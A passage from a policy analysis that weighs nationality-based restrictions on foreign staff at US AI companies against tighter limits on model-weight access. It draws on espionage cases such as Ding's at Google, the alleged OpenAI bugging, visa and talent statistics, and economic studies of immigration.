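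When BIS deleted the control on model weights in November, it also deleted the exemption for regular employees. The exemption is unnecessary while weights need no license, but a future control would not automatically include the protection that the Diffusion Rule gave foreign staff.

Officials have also left open the possibility of another order. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force and responsible for its relations with AI companies. In an October interview, he called export controls an appropriate way to keep those companies in line and cited past limits on foreign nationals' use of a technology as a precedent. Michael has claimed that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A company that received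 another such order would have to shut out its foreign staff first and apply for their licenses afterward.

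## What restricting foreign staff would do to American AI

Some supporters of restrictions believe secrets reach other governments through foreign staff. Opponents reply that foreign researchers are a large part of why the United States leads in AI. Both can be right, because an engineer who improves a company's models also knows how they work. Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how many leaks it would prevent and how much useful work it would stop.

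### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Ding was in talks to lead technology at a Chinese start-up, and later founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

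Prosecutors alleged that he avoided detection by pasting text into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. They also said a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. He said the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding came to want to make money off the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google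 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

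The Ding case is good evidence that an employee can carry valuable designs out of an AI company, but poor evidence that Beijing directs such people. Law360's *USA v. Ding* records that Chhabria said in 2025 he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country. Officials worried about national security may not care who gave the orders, since a supercomputer in Shanghai could serve the Chinese state whoever built it. But an order like the one of June 2026 would not have stopped Ding, because it covered the use of two finished models and he took designs.

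### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The suspect is Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

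Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers reply that he had booked the family's flights for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. No jury has heard the case. Combs (2026) reports in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that Alfozan left custody in November. Prosecutors have asked a judge to send him back, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

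Lawyers for the former OpenAI worker accused of bugging a conference room say he has been a permanent resident since 2020 and was weeks from his citizenship interview, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). If so, he was not a foreign person under export law, and even a complete ban on foreign persons would not have affected his access. Security researchers in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) say instead that companies need tighter limits on what any employee can access.

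### How often foreign staff are the source

Nobody keeps a full count of leaks from AI companies. The closest substitute is a list by CSIS, a Washington think tank, of 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and early 2023. Hacking played a part in 46 percent of them. Chinese soldiers and officials were behind 49 percent, private Chinese citizens 41 percent, and people who were not Chinese, usually Americans, the remaining 10 percent. The list covers every kind of secret, and it includes only cases that were detected and made public. If investigators look hardest at Chinese employees, they will catch more of those employees, who will then make up a larger share of the list.

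The known leaks of AI technology are too few for percentages, but they happened in very different ways:

- In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, The New York Times later reported.
- In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.
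- Anthropic exposed hundreds of thousands of lines of its own source code through a faulty update to its AI agent. According to CPO Magazine, it sent takedown requests for more than 8,000 online copies.

Employees also take secrets from one American company to another. Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, downloaded files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving, and Uber then bought his start-up. He pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, longer than Ding's sentence, though President Trump later pardoned him. Chinese developers can also learn a good deal without an insider by reading published research or distilling American models.

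AI companies say they take espionage seriously. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and built "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices, according to a summary of a Financial Times investigation (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Meta keeps its main AI laboratory in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence officers to watch for threats among its own employees.

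Anthropic also told investors that it expects to remain a target of people "seeking employment under false identities", and that foreign states may put pressure on staff after they join. A ban by nationality does little to stop people using false identities, because it relies on the documents an applicant presents. The North Korean programmers who have taken remote jobs at hundreds of American companies usually posed as Americans. The risk of pressure is a better argument for a ban, because Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the intelligence services. But many naturalized Americans, who would be exempt, also have relatives in China whom officials could threaten.

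### Whom the figures on foreign talent count

Export law restricts foreign persons, but most figures on AI talent count people by birthplace or education. Those figures would count an American citizen born and educated in Delhi as foreign, although the deemed-export rule does not apply to her. The rule does apply to a Canadian who came to Stanford at 18 and has lived in California on temporary visas ever since, even though he has no foreign degree.

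Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, cite an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. That group includes naturalized citizens, green card holders and Americans who studied abroad, so the estimate doesn't provide a useful minimum for the number of foreign persons.

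They also cite the *Global AI Talent Tracker* by MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. MacroPolo sampled authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of each author's first degree as a stand-in for origin. In the last edition, which used the 2022 conference, 38 percent of the top researchers working at American institutions had a first degree from China and 37 percent from the United States. The Just Security article gives 38 percent as the share among all authors at the 2024 conference and others like it, but MacroPolo's figure for authors worldwide was 47 percent in 2022, up from 29 percent in 2019.

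The country where researchers earned their first degree is a reasonable guide to where they grew up, but it can't be used to tell who has since become a US citizen. Data from conference papers also leaves out many company researchers, because the leading developers now publish little of their best work.

Visa counts come closer to the legal category. Anthropic had 219 H-1B workers approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman. In the first nine months of fiscal year 2025 alone, the government approved about 10,000 H-1B workers at Amazon, 5,200 at Microsoft, 5,100 at Meta and 4,200 at Google. The four larger companies' totals include renewals and every kind of job.

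| Figure | Whom it counts | Would a ban on foreign persons apply to them? |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States, 2023 (CSET) | Foreign-born or foreign-educated people | To an unknown share |
| 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions, 2022 (MacroPolo) | People with a first degree from China | To an unknown share |
| More than half of new American doctorates in computer science (National Science Foundation) | Students on temporary visas | Yes, until they get green cards |
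| 219 people at Anthropic, fiscal years 2021–2026 (Rahman) | Workers approved for H-1B visas | Yes, until they get green cards |

The Anthropic figure leaves out foreigners on other visas, including O-1 visas and the work permits that recent graduates use. It may include people who have left or become permanent residents. AI companies do not publish how many of their research staff are foreign persons today, so the available figures cannot show how many researchers a ban would shut out. They do support the claim that the United States depends heavily on immigrants.

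### Visa rules in late 2026

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions, mainly for workers still abroad. A federal judge in Washington upheld it that December, but a judge later blocked it, as Rahman reported in October 2026. The administration has separately proposed a fee of $103,265 on some petitions. It also wants to end the 60-day grace period for foreign workers who lose a job to look for another.

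A fee of that size would hardly deter a frontier company from hiring a researcher paid millions of dollars, but it could easily deter a university or a small start-up, where many such researchers begin. A change to the H-1B lottery may even help the large AI companies, because since early 2026 it has given better odds to applicants with higher wages for their occupation and area.

Green card delays affect export controls more directly, because they keep more engineers under the deemed-export rule even if the rule doesn't change. The administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labor certification program, a key step toward many employment-based green cards. Indian and Chinese applicants already wait years because the law limits each country's share.

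### Moving the work abroad

Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied what multinational companies did when they could not get H-1B visas. The annual cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in fiscal year 2004, which hurt companies that relied heavily on the visas much more than it hurt others. She compared the two groups and also used later years in which a lottery decided who got visas. For each visa a company failed to get, it hired about 0.4 people at its foreign offices. The most international companies hired about 0.9. The new jobs went mainly to Canada, India and China.

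If an American AI company responded in the same way to losing 100 foreign engineers, it would hire 40 to 90 people abroad. The company would keep much of the expertise, but the United States would lose the engineers' salaries and taxes, and any companies they might have founded there. Security might also suffer, because an office in Bangalore is harder for American investigators to watch than one in San Francisco.

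The comparison is imperfect because a visa cap keeps people out of the country but lets them work for the company elsewhere, whereas the June order applied to foreign persons wherever they were. Anthropic could not have avoided it by moving an engineer to Vancouver. An engineer subject to such a ban could regain access to advanced models only by changing status or employer, and some of those employers are foreign. Glennon's estimates also cover ordinary skilled workers, who are easier to replace than leading researchers.

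### The China Initiative and the 2020 student ban

The China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage and related crimes, ran from November 2018 to February 2022. MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases with 148 defendants, almost 90 percent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many others, prosecutors accused academics of concealing Chinese funding or affiliations, and several of those cases collapsed.

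Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities as the campaign ended. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Thinking about leaving is easier than leaving, so the second figure probably overstates how many would go.

In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues measured behavior instead, using résumés and publications to compare ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who came became 4 percent less likely to stay afterward. Many went to other English-speaking countries. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent. The method cannot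 separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of the trade war and general hostility in those years, but the results suggest that most of the loss comes from people who never arrive, which a company's resignation figures would not show.

In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. CSET estimated that this could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate programs in science and engineering each year. Because the pandemic also closed consulates and borders, enrollment figures cannot show how many students the rule itself kept away. The rule was narrower than a ban on all Chinese nationals, but some of the universities it covered train many of China's best engineers.

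### Whether researchers are leaving

Most top Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Fewer newcomers may be replacing those who leave. The Institute of International Education found that new foreign enrollment at American universities fell 17 percent in fall 2025. That figure covers all subjects, and applicants may have been reacting to visa delays as much as to hostility.

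China is competing for the same people. Khawam and Schnabel point to its Qiming recruitment program and to President Xi's goal of a competitive advantage in talent by 2035. China also depends less on American training than it once did. Researchers at the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 contributors to DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. This weakens the fear that every Chinese engineer who leaves California will transform a Chinese laboratory, and also the case for keeping such engineers away from American models, because China can build strong models without them.

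### Jobs for American workers

Supporters of visa limits expect companies to hire Americans instead. H-1B lotteries offer a good test, because chance decides which of two similar companies gets a visa. Doran, Gelber and Isen compared winners and losers in the lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. They found no significant effect on patents, and an extra visa raised a company's total employment only modestly at most, so the foreign worker largely took the place of somebody else. By contrast, Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2024) studied the larger lottery of 2007 and found that winning companies grew, were more likely to survive, and on balance did not displace college-educated Americans.

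The results may differ because the studies covered different companies. Doran and colleagues studied lotteries for the last few visas of the year, in which small companies were prominent, while the 2007 lottery covered many more applicants. Neither study examined an industry as short of specialists as AI is now.

Immigration can hurt American programmers even when it benefits the country as a whole. Bound, Khanna and Morales estimated that without the foreign computer scientists who arrived in the 1990s, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6 to 5.1 percent more in 2001, and 6.1 to 10.8 percent more Americans would have worked in the field. Consumers, shareholders and workers in other occupations benefited from the immigration. Similarly, Borjas and Doran found that after Soviet mathematicians emigrated in the early 1990s, Americans who worked on the same problems published less,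 partly because the number of university posts hardly grew.

The quotas of the 1920s are closer to a ban by nationality, since they cut immigration from eastern and southern Europe. Moser and San found that American scientists afterward produced about two-thirds fewer additional patents in the fields where those immigrants had worked than in other fields, which suggests that the immigrants had made their American colleagues more inventive.

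AI companies today resemble the growing companies in the 2007 lottery more than the mathematics departments of the 1990s. They compete for scarce researchers, and their spending on computing creates work for many other people. A ban might raise the pay of American researchers, but it would probably not create many more jobs for Americans at frontier companies, at least in the short run, because specialists take years to train. If demand for AI researchers fell, perhaps because AI did more of their work, restrictions would protect more American jobs than they do now.

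### A ban by nationality or limits on weights

Some companies already limit access to weights regardless of nationality. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and advised companies to keep fewer copies and give fewer people access to them. In 2025 Anthropic began to cap the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The cap works because weights are very large. A model of two trillion numbers, at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. At a cap of one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy it, which gives the company time to notice.

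The same cap would not protect a training method, which may fit on one page or in an engineer's head. The known cases show how much each approach would miss.

| Case | What leaked | Would a ban on foreign staff have prevented it? | Would tight limits on weights have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Chip and data-center designs | Only if it covered designs and he had no green card | No |
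| Alfozan at OpenAI (alleged) | Recordings and confidential files | No, if he was a permanent resident | No |
| OpenAI hack, 2023 | Staff discussions | No | No |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Unknown, because nobody has publicly identified the leaker | Yes, if Meta had kept every copy in-house |
| Anthropic's faulty update | Source code | No | No |
| Distillation | A model's answers | No | No |

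Neither approach would have prevented most of these leaks, but banning foreign staff from using a company's best models would disrupt far more work than limiting access to the weights. Suppose a company has 3,000 technical staff, of whom 900 are foreign persons, and 60 people can copy its weights. The ban would interrupt the work of all 900, while the limit would inconvenience the 60, including the Americans among them, and most of those could still train and study the model through a system that prevents copying.

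A ban limited to Chinese nationals would disrupt fewer people's work and focus on the country that most worries officials. But it would affect the largest foreign group among top AI researchers, and it would not have covered Alfozan. Its main advantage is speed, which makes it more defensible as a brief emergency measure than as a permanent rule.

Limits on access to model weights deserve priority because a thief who gets the weights has a finished model without paying to train it. To stop someone like Ding, a company would also have to restrict chip designs and training methods to the people whose projects need them. These restrictions slow everyone down, since engineers often solve problems by reading another team's work. But they also apply to a citizen who plans to join a competitor and an applicant with a false American passport.
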